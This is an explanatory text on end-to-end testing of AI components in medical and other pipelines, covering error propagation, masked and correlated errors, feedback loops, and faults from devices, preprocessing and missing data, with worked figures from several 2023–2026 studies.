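# End-to-end testing of AI components in clinical and other workflows: how errors travel and how people respond to what they are shown

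## What surrounds an AI model in use, and what different tests measure

An AI model in medicine is usually a program that takes in patient data, such as an image or a set of blood results, and returns a score or a category. Other equipment and software capture and prepare the data, and further software turns the score into a message on a screen. A clinician reads the message and acts on it, and the hospital stores the outcome for other people and programs to use later. This sequence, from data capture to stored record, is a pipeline. Each step that takes an input and passes on an output, including the model, is a component. Driver-assistance systems and document-processing software have the same structure.

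End-to-end testing means running the whole pipeline, from raw input to final decision or record, and judging the final result. In the more familiar kind of evaluation, researchers give a model cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. A model can score very well this way and still make no difference to patients, or harm them, because of what happens before and after the model runs.

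### From the X-ray room to the record

One example is a tool that flags urgent chest X-rays. A family doctor sends a patient with a long-standing cough for an X-ray, and if the software rates the film as abnormal, it moves up the reading queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of such a system at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The steps here follow that trial. Most of the faults are invented but plausible, and none is a recorded incident at those hospitals.

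A radiographer first positions the patient and takes the image. If the patient cannot breathe in fully, the lower lungs look cloudy in the image, which can be mistaken for disease. The hospital's system then removes the patient's name and sends the image to the AI company's servers. Pre-processing is everything that happens to the data between capture and the model. A conversion step with the wrong brightness setting, for example, could erase a faint shadow before the image reaches the model.

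The model in the trial was a commercial product, qXR, which looks for 29 kinds of finding. It might give a low score to a small nodule behind the heart. A threshold then turns scores into a yes or a no: above it, the film counts as abnormal. Somebody chose that number on older images, and if a software update shifts the scores while the threshold stays where it was, the tool starts to flag too many films or too few. (The trial hospitals avoided this by running one unchanged version throughout.)

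Next, the model's answer has to reach the worklist, the on-screen queue from which radiologists choose which film to read. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), a systems designer interviewed at one of the trial hospitals explained that the result arrived as a one or a zero, which the hospital filed against the X-ray order and displayed in a worklist column. If the connection failed and the software filled the gap with zeros, a film the model had never analysed would look the same on the worklist as one in which it had found nothing. The threshold and the worklist column are both part of post-processing, which covers everything that happens to the model's output before a person or another program receives it.

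A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer then reads the film with the AI's marks available. A real example of a fault at this step comes from the interviews, in which radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was false, because they would have to answer for the decision. This closely resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. The reader then dictates a report, and dropping the "no" from "no evidence of a mass" reverses the finding. Finally, the report goes into the record, where the next doctor may read it instead of the film, and a research team may treat it as the correct answer when training another model.

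A propagated error is an error in one component caused by a wrong input from an earlier one. For example, a radiologist may read a film three days late because an earlier component wrongly output a zero, even though she made no mistake herself.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes this kind of trouble. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for work that a quick solution postpones and makes harder later. The paper estimates that machine-learning code might be at most 5% of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out. Its best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Because a model mixes its inputs together, a change to one can alter how it uses all the others. If a model has learned from a signal that was always somewhat off, its output gets worse when another team corrects the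 signal without notice. The paper rests on engineering experience and contains no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that testing each component once, on its own, cannot establish whether they work together.

### Component, integration and end-to-end tests

A component test gives one component inputs with known correct answers and checks what it returns. For the X-ray model, the inputs might be a few thousand films with findings that experts have verified. Such a test can show that the model overlooks small nodules, and because only one component is running, the error can be traced to it. However, the test often uses gold inputs, which are verified correct inputs that replace the real output of the previous component. A test on clean films cannot show how the model handles the films the hospital actually sends it.

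An integration test checks whether two or more components work correctly together. For example, it can check whether a result comes back attached to the right patient, and what appears in the column when the server is down. It would reveal the false zero, which no test of the model could find because the model never ran. Testers can also insert a deliberately wrong output, called a planted error, to see whether a later component or a person catches it.

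*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), a study at Stanford, shows how much the connection between data and model can matter. The researchers trained twelve models on records from the hospital's research database to predict whether a laboratory test would come back abnormal. Then for five weeks they ran the models on live data each time a clinician signed an order for one of the tests, without showing anyone the predictions. Running a system on live data while hiding its output from the people who make decisions is called silent running. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). All twelve scored lower on live data than on the stored records. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.69 for white blood cells and from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium, but by only 0.01 for calcium,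 well within the margin of error.

Corbin and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the patients had changed, some data in the research database were not yet available at the moment of prediction, or the translation between the two data sources was imperfect. They did not separate the effects of these three. The first probably played some part, since the live magnesium patients were on average nine years older than those in the stored set. Because nobody saw the predictions, the exercise could not show what clinicians would have done with them.

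Only an end-to-end test covers that last stretch, and LungIMPACT comes close to one. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue for immediate reading. On the other days, the queue kept its usual order, but whoever wrote the report could still see the AI's marks. Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays and traced the patients through to CT scan (a more detailed X-ray examination) and diagnosis. The median wait for a report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 without. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The median wait for a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

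The flag worked as intended, but patients did not measurably benefit, probably because of limits later in the workflow. Woznitza and colleagues point to hospitals' limited capacity to report films immediately and organise the next tests. Staff told Stavropoulou and colleagues much the same, saying that a faster report is of little use if no CT slot is free. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the trial team, radiographers read the film immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Even a thorough test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the effect of these later steps.

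A disappointing final result in an end-to-end test does not show which component is responsible. The LungIMPACT team could tell where time was lost only because they had also recorded when each report was finished. A good final result can also hide faults. If radiologists dismiss every false flag, the reports will be correct, and a badly chosen threshold may go unnoticed until nobody has time to dismiss the flags. LungIMPACT also compared only two ways of ordering the queue. Because the AI's marks were available in both groups, the trial cannot show whether having the AI at all makes reports better or worse.

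### Counting right and wrong answers

The measures used to score these tests usually come from a table of four counts. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) provide a small example in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. They ran their AI system for prostate cancer on 150 scanned slides from needle biopsies, which are thin cores of tissue that a pathologist examines for cancer. Two specialists had agreed on the correct diagnosis for each slide.

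| | Specialists: cancer | Specialists: benign |
|---|---|---|
| AI: cancer | 109 | 3 |
| AI: benign | 0 | 38 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags as positive, here 109 of 109, or 100%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, here 38 of 41, or 92.7%. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The measure that matters to a clinician with a flag on the screen is positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Here it is 109 of 112, or 97%.

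That 97% positive predictive value does not carry over to other settings, because it depends on how common the disease is. Cancer was present in 73% of the test slides, whereas in LungIMPACT, lung cancer followed 0.6% of the X-rays. If a tool with the sensitivity and specificity in the table were used on 10,000 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, it would flag all 60 and about 727 of the 9,940 without cancer. Its positive predictive value would be below 8%, meaning that roughly twelve in every thirteen flags would be false.

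Sensitivity and specificity also depend on which cases are included. Woznitza and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.98 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), based on 11 correct flags, 447 false ones, 3 misses and 27,800 correct negatives. These counts come only from the 28,261 films on which the AI and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding. They exclude films on which the two agreed about every finding, presumably including many of the obvious cases, so the rates do not describe how the tool performs across all patients.

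Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of a hundred films a 0.8 probability of being abnormal, about eighty of them turn out to be abnormal. The table above doesn't show calibration, because it records only which side of the threshold each slide fell on. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every score were halved, the order would stay the same, but a film that had scored 0.8 would now score 0.4 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Saraf and colleagues warn that a different scanner or staining method could affect their own system in a similar way, so that cancer still ranks above benign tissue but the old threshold no longer fits.

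### What the prostate-biopsy result leaves open

The system detected cancer in all 109 slides that contained it. Eleven pathologists read the same slides without AI, and their majority verdict missed two of the cancers, both small. The published confidence interval for the system's sensitivity, 100% to 100%, cannot be right, because a system that missed 2.7% of cancers would still have about a one in twenty chance of detecting cancer in all 109 slides.

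The system also assigns each cancer a Grade Group from 1 to 5, which doctors use in choosing between treatment and monitoring. It matched the specialists on 57 of the 109 malignant slides, graded 47 too high and graded 5 too low. It misgraded all four Grade Group 1 tumours. It also assigned Grade Group 5 to two benign slides, one with folded tissue and one with a staining flaw. Saraf and colleagues report a weighted agreement score of 0.87 out of 1, which is high because near misses lower it only slightly. The score also does not show that almost all the errors were overestimates, a point they concede.

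No pathologist in the study worked with the AI's output, so we don't know what one would do with these grades. Finding out takes a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without the system. It measures human-AI team performance, which is the accuracy of the decisions people make with the system. Saraf and colleagues measured the AI alone and the pathologists alone, and team performance can't be worked out from those two results. A careful pathologist may see the fold in the tissue and reject the false Grade Group 5. A less confident one may accept an inflated grade, and a man with a slow-growing tumour could then lose the option of monitoring. The two small cancers might still have been missed, since a pathologist who had already judged the tissue benign might dismiss the highlight as another false alarm. Saraf and colleagues say that their results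 do not establish a clinical benefit, and they call for a study in which pathologists read the same cases with and without the AI's help.

The earlier steps were also tested under favourable conditions. Two experienced pathologists checked the quality of every slide before the test, the team left out incomplete and badly out-of-focus scans, and all the images came from one scanner. Slides with minor flaws stayed in, so these were not quite gold inputs, but they were much better than the worst a busy laboratory produces. If a scanner cuts off the part of a core that contains the tumour, the system can return a benign result even when the model works correctly.

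Processing took 45 seconds to a minute per slide, not counting uploading, transfer, preparation or the pathologist's review. A typical biopsy produces 12 to 18 cores, each of which could trigger a false alarm, and the pathologist has to combine them into a single diagnosis. The test set held at most two slides from any one biopsy, so the test did not cover the diagnosis a patient would receive.

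## How errors combine from one stage to the next

The obvious way to estimate a pipeline's accuracy is to multiply the accuracies of its components. Lin and Yeh (2026) do this in *meta-pipe* for a program that uses language models to carry out systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a medical question and pool their results. The program has ten stages, including searching databases, choosing studies, extracting numbers, running the statistics and writing the paper. If each stage were right 95% of the time and errors at different stages were independent, all ten would be right in 0.95¹⁰ of cases, or about 60%.

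The 95% is only an illustration, since Lin and Yeh describe the program's design and report no accuracy data. They think 60% is much too pessimistic. The program stops at five points for a person to make a decision, and that person may correct an earlier mistake. Many errors also don't lead to further errors. If the program wrongly excludes a study, that study is missing, but the later stages handle the remaining ones just as well. Ordinary code does the statistics, so the language model can't introduce errors there.

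These points are reasonable, but the problem remains. Lin and Yeh themselves say that nobody has measured whether the human decisions make the pipeline more or less accurate. A missing study can also matter a great deal, because a typical review in their cost estimate covers 5 to 10 studies. If the program drops the one large trial that found harm, the review will reach the wrong conclusion even if every later stage works perfectly, because the trial is no longer in the data. But dropping a small trial that agrees with the rest would barely change the result.

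The product rule therefore estimates how often a case passes through every stage without an error, which is narrower than end-to-end accuracy. It also assumes that errors at different stages are independent. If ten stages each fail on 5% of cases, 95% of cases get through without an error when every stage fails on the same cases, but only 50% do when no two stages fail on the same case. End-to-end accuracy can be higher than the share of error-free cases, because a case with an error at an intermediate stage can still produce a correct final result.

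### What happens after an upstream error

A better calculation looks at two stages at a time, one upstream (earlier in the pipeline) and one downstream (later), and separates the cases by whether the upstream stage was right:

final error rate = P(upstream wrong) × P(final wrong | upstream wrong) + P(upstream right) × P(final wrong | upstream right)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent. To use it, testers have to record the intermediate result for each case as well as the final one.

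*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) records both for software that reads dashboards, which are screens full of charts. A user might ask it to find the highest bar in the lower-left chart. The first component picks out that chart and crops the picture to it. The second finds the bar in the cropped picture and draws a box around it. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. No human makes decisions in this pipeline, so the arithmetic is easier to follow.

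| First component's crop | Cases | Final answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| Right | 376 | 150 | 40% |
| All | 414 | 174 | 42% |

Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.092 × 0.632 + 0.908 × 0.399, which is 0.058 + 0.362, or 0.42.

A wrong crop makes a wrong answer much more likely, with 63% of wrong crops leading to wrong answers, compared with about 40% of crops that counted as right. However, wrong crops are rare, so most wrong answers come after a crop that counted as right. If the first component became perfect, and the 38 cases with wrong crops then failed only as often as the others, the final error rate would fall from 42% to 40%. This reduction is the share of cases with upstream errors multiplied by the difference between the two error rates, here 0.092 × 0.233, or about 2 percentage points. An engineer who knew only the 63% figure might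 well spend months improving the first component, even though this would do little to reduce the final error rate.

That estimate assumes that the bad crops cause the extra errors. The 38 cases might instead be unusually crowded dashboards on which the second component would have failed anyway, in which case perfect crops would help less. Zhang and colleagues also ran the second component on correct crops drawn by hand (gold inputs), which allows a direct check. It got 252 of the 414 cases right, compared with 240 in the real pipeline. The gain of 2.9 percentage points is slightly larger than the formula predicted.

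The 38 cases were no harder for the second component than the rest. Given a correct crop, it failed on 11 of them (29%), compared with 40% of the rest, though with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The gain was also uneven, with 2 more correct answers out of 214 in one part of the data and 10 more out of 200 in the other, so its exact size is uncertain.

In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different pipeline, which used language models to turn the peer reviews of 3,900 scientific papers into a benchmark for AI reviewers. One step sorts the reviewers' comments into categories. Where an author disputed a comment, a later step decides whether the reviewer was wrong. PhD students checked the results for 50 papers and found that the later step erred on 31.41% of the correctly sorted text and 47.45% of the missorted text.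 About 89% of the text was sorted correctly, so the later step's overall error rate was 33.2%. Perfect sorting would lower that rate by less than 2 percentage points, even if missorting caused the whole difference.

Part of the 16-point difference probably comes from difficult papers, as Deng and colleagues say. A paper with ambiguous comments and a vague discussion is hard to sort and also hard to judge. The errors were concentrated in certain papers. The later decisions were all correct for 48% of the papers and all wrong for 18%, with few papers near the middle. The 47.45% figure rests on about a ninth of the text from 50 papers, so two decimal places overstate its precision.

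Perfecting the upstream step would have helped only a little in both pipelines because that step was usually right. With the same error rates on right and wrong crops, a dashboard reader that chose the wrong crop in 40% of cases would gain about 9 points from perfect crops. Perfecting the upstream step also helps more when an upstream error nearly always ruins the result. In the earlier chest X-ray example, an urgent film that wrongly appears on the worklist as a zero would almost always lose its place at the front of the queue.

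### Primary and propagated errors

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models how errors spread through the software of an automated vehicle. It distinguishes primary errors, which a component makes regardless of the quality of its input, from propagated errors, which are caused by faulty input. For example, a detector makes a primary error if it misses a car in a clear camera image, but if it misses the car because fog has spoiled the image, both the miss and the resulting wrong map of the road are propagated errors.

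The two errors need different repairs. Better training may fix a detector that misses cars in good images, while misses caused by bad images may need a better camera. An error log doesn't distinguish them, because it records a missed car either way. Even when the image was bad, the detector might have missed the car in a good one.

In the dashboard study, the second component ran on every case twice, once with the real crop and once with a correct one, so propagated errors can be separated fairly directly from the second component's own. Of the 174 wrong final answers, 144 were still wrong with the correct crop, so the second component would have failed anyway. The other 30 became right, so they were propagated errors.

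Half of those 30 followed a crop that counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues explain that a crop can overlap the chart enough to pass and still cut off the bar the user asked about. The conditional formula is also weak here, because its result depends on what the testers accept as a correct upstream output. A pass mark that suits the upstream component may be too lenient for the component that uses its output. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a margin around the crop, or checking that it contains everything the next component needs.

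A vehicle on the road can't drive through the same second of traffic again with a perfect image, so Pan and colleagues estimate the split from the timing of the errors. They assume that each component makes primary errors at a constant rate. Every upstream error then raises the downstream error rate at once, and the increase fades as newer images replace the bad one:

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

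Here λ(t) is the downstream error rate at time t, λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, and the tⱼ are the times of earlier upstream errors. Each upstream error raises the downstream rate by α, and β sets how quickly that increase fades. The sum adds up what remains of these increases at time t. A missed car is therefore more likely to be a propagated error if it comes just after a bad image than if it comes long afterwards.

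Pan and colleagues first tried the method on computer-generated errors, whose true rates they knew. Two upstream components each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and one downstream component made 0.5 on its own, its primary rate. Each upstream error led on average to 0.3 further errors downstream, so propagation accounted for 0.12 of the downstream component's total rate of 0.62, or about a fifth. From the timing of the errors alone, the method came close to the true values, estimating 0.48 for the primary rate and just under 0.3 for the effect of each upstream error.

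The estimates got worse when the researchers cut the record into many short pieces to speed up the calculation, because they then counted an upstream error as a possible cause only if it fell in the same piece as the downstream error. With 500 pieces, the estimated primary rate rose to 0.53 and the estimated effect of each upstream error fell to 0.25. The method counted some propagated errors as primary ones. A hospital that looked for an error's consequences only within one shift or one visit would probably make the same mistake.

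The generated errors also followed the model's own assumptions, so this test can't show whether those assumptions are realistic. The assumption that errors fade seems plausible for driving, because a new image soon replaces a bad one, but it often won't hold in a hospital. A wrong allergy in a patient's record doesn't fade, and it may do no harm until someone prescribes the drug years later. Pan and colleagues also assume that errors reach a stage only through the one directly before it. But a wrong patient name attached to an X-ray could pass through the image model without affecting it and cause trouble only when the result reaches the record.

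### Errors with a common cause

Engineers often add a second component so that one can make up for the other's failures. This works best when the two fail on different occasions. Automated vehicles may combine a camera with a laser scanner, but bad weather can affect both at the same time.

In a driving simulator, Pan and colleagues inserted errors into the camera and laser object detectors, with probabilities based on published findings. The probability was zero for both detectors in clear weather and 0.60 for both in fog. In snow, it was 0.40 for the camera detector and 0.25 for the laser detector. Suppose a car spends half its time in clear weather and half in fog. Each detector then fails 30% of the time, and multiplying these averages (0.3 × 0.3) suggests that both fail together 9% of the time. The correct figure is 18%, because all the failures happen in fog, where both detectors fail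 together 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

The same problem arises when a language model checks its own work. In Lin and Yeh's program, the model screens each study twice, and low agreement between the two passes signals a need for human review. Lin and Yeh point out that agreement measures only how stable the model's decisions are. A model that misapplies the inclusion criteria on the first pass will probably misapply them the same way on the second, so agreement will be high even though the decisions are wrong.

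High agreement between models is likewise no substitute for checking whether they are right. Deng and colleagues chose the model for each step by how closely it agreed with five other leading models. For deciding disputes between reviewers and authors, the best model scored 89 out of 100 for agreement. When the PhD students checked the finished benchmark, they found that it had correctly identified reviewers' errors in such disputes only 67% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second also includes mistakes from earlier steps.

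A model and a human reader can also err for the same reason. If a patient moves during a scan, the blur may hide a tumour from both the software and the radiologist. Multiplying their separate miss rates, measured mostly on good scans, would underestimate how often both miss a tumour.

### Masked errors and errors that cancel

An error is masked when the final result is right despite it. Of the 38 wrong crops in the dashboard study, 14 still led to a correct answer. In 12 of those, according to Zhang and colleagues, the crop was badly placed but still contained the target, and the second component found it. Similarly, in a vehicle with two detectors, one can mask a miss by the other. The fault remains, as it does when radiologists dismiss false flags.

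The same component can mask an earlier error or pass it on, depending on its design. For example, a wide crop can still include the target when its centre is badly placed, while a tight crop can miss it and lead to a wrong answer. This is another reason an average propagation rate may not hold after a small design change.

Two errors can also cancel each other. If a scanner makes images slightly too dark and the conversion software then brightens them slightly too much, the model may receive normal images. In two of the dashboard cases, the crop was wrong and the second component would have failed on the correct crop, but the final answer was right. In 16 more cases, the crop passed and the answer was right, but a perfect crop led to a wrong answer. Perhaps including a little more or less of the surrounding picture was enough to change the result.

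The gain of 12 correct answers from perfect crops is therefore a net figure, with 30 answers corrected and 18 spoiled. A repair can do more harm than good if later components had come to depend on most of the upstream errors, as with the corrected signal that Sculley and colleagues describe. After improving any component, testers should rerun the whole pipeline and check which results changed, since the average can hide new errors. In medicine, 18 newly wrong diagnoses would need an explanation even if 30 others had become right.

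### Errors that come back

In the examples so far, errors travel in only one direction. Many workflows also contain loops, in which the output of one round becomes part of the input to the next. If a referral tool sends patients to the wrong clinic, they need new appointments, which add to the scheduling tool's load. A wrong statement in one consultation note can also reappear in the next.

Suppose that each round produces e new errors, and that a fraction f of all the errors present comes back in the following round. The total T then settles where T = e + fT, which gives

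T = e / (1 − f)

If 20 new errors occur each week and half of each week's total returns the next week, there are 20 errors in the first week, 30 in the second and 35 in the third, and the number levels off at 40. If 90% return, it levels off at 200 but is only about 82 after five weeks, so a short trial would greatly underestimate the problem. If f, the fraction that returns, reaches 1, the total grows until something outside the loop stops it. The formula treats f as constant, but in real workplaces it rarely is. Staff may notice a recurring mistake and correct it, or they may become so busy with the consequences that they miss more of them.

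*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a simulation of such a loop. Five AI tools do the administrative work of a primary-care practice: scheduling, documentation, coding (choosing the billing code for a visit), billing and referrals. The simulation covers 1,000 artificial patients and repeats the calculation 100 times. Its main measure, the Cascade Amplification Factor, is 1.0 when errors add up across the tools, higher when they grow faster than that, and lower when they partly cancel.

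| Simulated tools | Factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
| All five, no loop | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| All five, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

The errors of the five tools did little more than add up without the loop, but adding it more than doubled the factor, to well above the 1.2 that the study had set in advance as clinically relevant. About 61% of the simulated harm with all five tools concerned patients' care, mainly treatment or other help they should have received but didn't. That is a high share for tools usually considered low-risk because they only do paperwork.

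These results depend on the simulation's inputs, which include a 2% rise in the amount of work billed, an 8-percentage-point shift towards higher-paid visit codes and a 28% error rate in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. These figures come from published evidence, but they describe changes and errors at particular points in the workflow. They don't measure how much of one tool's error reaches the next, or how much returns through the loop, so whoever builds the simulation presumably has to assume both. The intervals probably reflect only how much the results varied between the 100 runs, so they would be just as narrow if the assumptions were badly wrong. The code is public, so others can rerun the simulation with different assumptions.

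The study concludes that regulating each tool separately is not enough, and that feedback between tools is the decisive thing to regulate. The simulation is a good reason to look for feedback loops, but it can't show how common or how strong they are in real practices. If the simple formula applied here, the rise from 1.009 to 2.245 would mean that about 55% of the errors come back in each round. A practice could check whether that is realistic by measuring what share of its misdirected referrals return as new appointments.

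## Errors and biases that enter before the model runs

Many of the errors that reach a medical model begin in the device that takes the measurement or in the software that prepares the data. A wrong number or distorted image in the usual format passes the format checks that software generally runs, and the model then returns a normal-looking score.

### The measuring device

X-ray machines from different manufacturers can produce noticeably different images of the same breast because their detectors and processing differ. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial cancer-detection AI on 22,673 screening mammograms from six Swiss sites. The sites used three makes of machine, all covered by the AI's licence. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and a threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity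 over the whole set.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |

On the Philips machines, the AI missed 12 of 35 cancers. The radiologists missed 2, both of which the AI flagged. Lowering the threshold for Philips machines to 16 recovered 4 of the 12, but the AI still performed much worse on them than on the other machines.

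With only 35 cancers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The three machines also imaged different women, who may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, but the gap in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI's training included too few images from this Philips machine.

Staff at a Philips site would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A score of 3 is valid, and since most women at a screening clinic don't have cancer, a low number of flags would seem reassuring.

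The same machine can also start producing different images after an update. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that an AI's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. An upgrade that lowered the AI's scores would be more dangerous, because the fall in recalls would look like an improvement to the clinic, whereas a jump that large is hard to miss.

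In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe the change in the images after that upgrade as hardly visible to the human eye. Their audit covered 498 mammography systems in the UK. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Five centres with Fujifilm machines used five different image-processing settings, and the dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. They didn't run an AI on any of these systems, so the audit doesn't show how much this variation in the inputs would change the scores.

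Hospitals can't easily check afterwards how a change in image processing affects an AI's scores. They would need to put earlier unprocessed images through the new processing, but the NHS breast screening programme doesn't routinely keep those images because of storage costs, as Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. Poor sound recordings can also cause errors, such as leading an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, to write down the wrong word.

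### The wrong image or the wrong record

A good image can still be attached to the wrong patient. For *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) collected ultrasound images of fetal heads at a clinic in the US state of Georgia, each paired with a measurement from the hospital record. They then traced the skulls by hand in the 28 usable images. Seventeen tracings agreed with the record to within about 5%, one differed by 8%, and the other ten differed by at least 17%. The gap between 8% and 17% suggests that those ten images were paired with the wrong records, not that the tracing was careless. They also found one fetus entered under two patient numbers.

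This was a small research collection, so the rate is weak evidence about hospitals in general. A model could not have detected the fault. It would have measured the head in the picture correctly, and the result would have been recorded under the wrong pregnancy. The fault also makes accuracy tests unreliable, because a correct answer counts as an error when the reference belongs to somebody else. Gao and colleagues therefore left the ten cases out of their accuracy figures.

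Some input images are unusable or show the wrong body part. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) removed about 6% of its raw images because they were blank, extremely dark or bright, noisy, or not of a chest. If a hand X-ray reaches a model that covers only chest findings, the model will still return scores for them.

Most images also lacked a label for the direction of the X-ray. The team trained a second model to infer it, and that model was right 99.4% of the time on held-out patients. It still introduced some errors, such as labelling a cropped front view as a side view.

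### Changes to shape, sharpness and units

Software usually has to resize an image before a model can use it. Gao and colleagues measured how much this can reduce a model's accuracy. They trained a small model on hospital ultrasound images to outline the fetal head and calculate its circumference, which doctors use to estimate the length of a pregnancy. Its average error on hospital images was 2.3 mm. They then ran the unchanged model on 18 images from a handheld probe that costs $1,350.

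The model takes landscape images, but the probe produces portrait ones. The average error was 49.5 mm when the software squeezed the images to fit, and 16.1 mm when it kept their proportions and zoomed in on the head. The researchers reversed the squeeze before measuring each outline, so the extra error came from the model drawing worse outlines on distorted heads.

The heads averaged 312 mm in circumference, so an error of 49.5 mm is about 16%, or several weeks of growth at that stage of pregnancy. The output could still be a believable circumference for a fetus of a different age. The error grew by 47 mm between hospital and handheld images, and squeezing accounts for 33 mm of that, or about 70%, although Gao and colleagues put its share at about a third.

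Some of the remaining 16.1 mm arises because the hospital measurement was made on another machine. The model's average error was 10.5 mm against hand tracings of the same handheld images. In ten cases, the sonographer had also measured the handheld image directly, and the model's measurement was smaller every time, by 8.1 mm on average. A single correction constant reduced that disagreement to 3.5 mm. This kind of correction works better for a consistent error than a scattered one, and it requires measuring the error first.

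The same CT scan can produce smoother or sharper images, depending on a setting called the reconstruction kernel. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran the same detector on pairs of images that came from the same scans and differed only in the kernel. The detector finds and measures lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer.

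Across 155 nodules, the measured diameter changed by only 0.27 mm on average, but 8 nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm limit that doctors use to decide on follow-up. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit (margin of error 6% to 19%). The changes went in both directions, so some patients would get an unnecessary scan and others would miss one they needed.

The detector's confidence did not measurably change, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist would not have caught these nodules. Checking the file's label may not help either. In scans of a test object, two reconstruction methods carried the same label, "STANDARD", although Soliman could distinguish them almost perfectly by the noise and sharpness of the pixels. The study tested one detector, and others may react differently.

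Soliman also simulated changes to one property at a time. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, especially for small nodules, but did not change their measured size. A simulated change of kernel altered measured size but not confidence. However, it shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change of kernel, so it was not very realistic. Engineers who test a system by corrupting its inputs need to check the corruption against real examples.

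The thickness of the CT slices also affects detection. *Beyond Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Soliman (2026), found that the detector performed well on simulated low-dose scans but worse on slices 5 mm thick. A thick slice averages a small nodule with the air around it, so the nodule looks fainter.

Rescaling brightness can cause similar losses. An X-ray detector may record 4,096 shades of grey, while many models take 256, so every 16 original shades become one. If the software scales each image using its own darkest and brightest points, a metal implant can take up much of the range and leave less contrast for the lungs. Strong compression also discards fine detail. In each case the picture still looks clean, but the model cannot recover the lost information.

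Values can reach a model in the wrong units. A normal blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L equals about 100 mg/dL. If a model expects mg/dL and receives 5.5, a simple range check will reject the value, because no conscious patient has a glucose that low. Weight errors are harder to catch. A patient who weighs 150 pounds weighs 68 kg, but 150 kg is also a possible weight, so a missing conversion can pass a range check and more than double a drug dose calculated from weight.

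### Missing and late values

Most models need a number in every field, even when nobody has taken the measurement. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly from blood lactate, which rises in very ill patients. Doctors mostly order the test for patients who worry them. If a patient hasn't been tested, the software fills in a typical value, such as 1.0. The model then receives the same input for that patient as for one whose result was normal.

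If the laboratory connection fails overnight, the software fills in a lactate of 1.0 for every new patient. The ward receives fewer alerts, so staff have no reason to suspect a fault. Adding a field that records whether the test was done solves part of the problem. But the model may learn from past records that untested patients are usually healthy, and during the failure it would treat everyone on the ward as probably healthy. A more direct safeguard is to count how many values the software fills in each hour and alert staff when the number jumps.

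Data entered late cause a different error. A nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 14:00 but enters it at 17:00, correctly recording the measurement time as 14:00. A developer who trains a model on the stored record will assume the value was available at 15:00. In live use, a prediction at 15:00 has to rely on the morning's reading, which may be from before the patient became ill.

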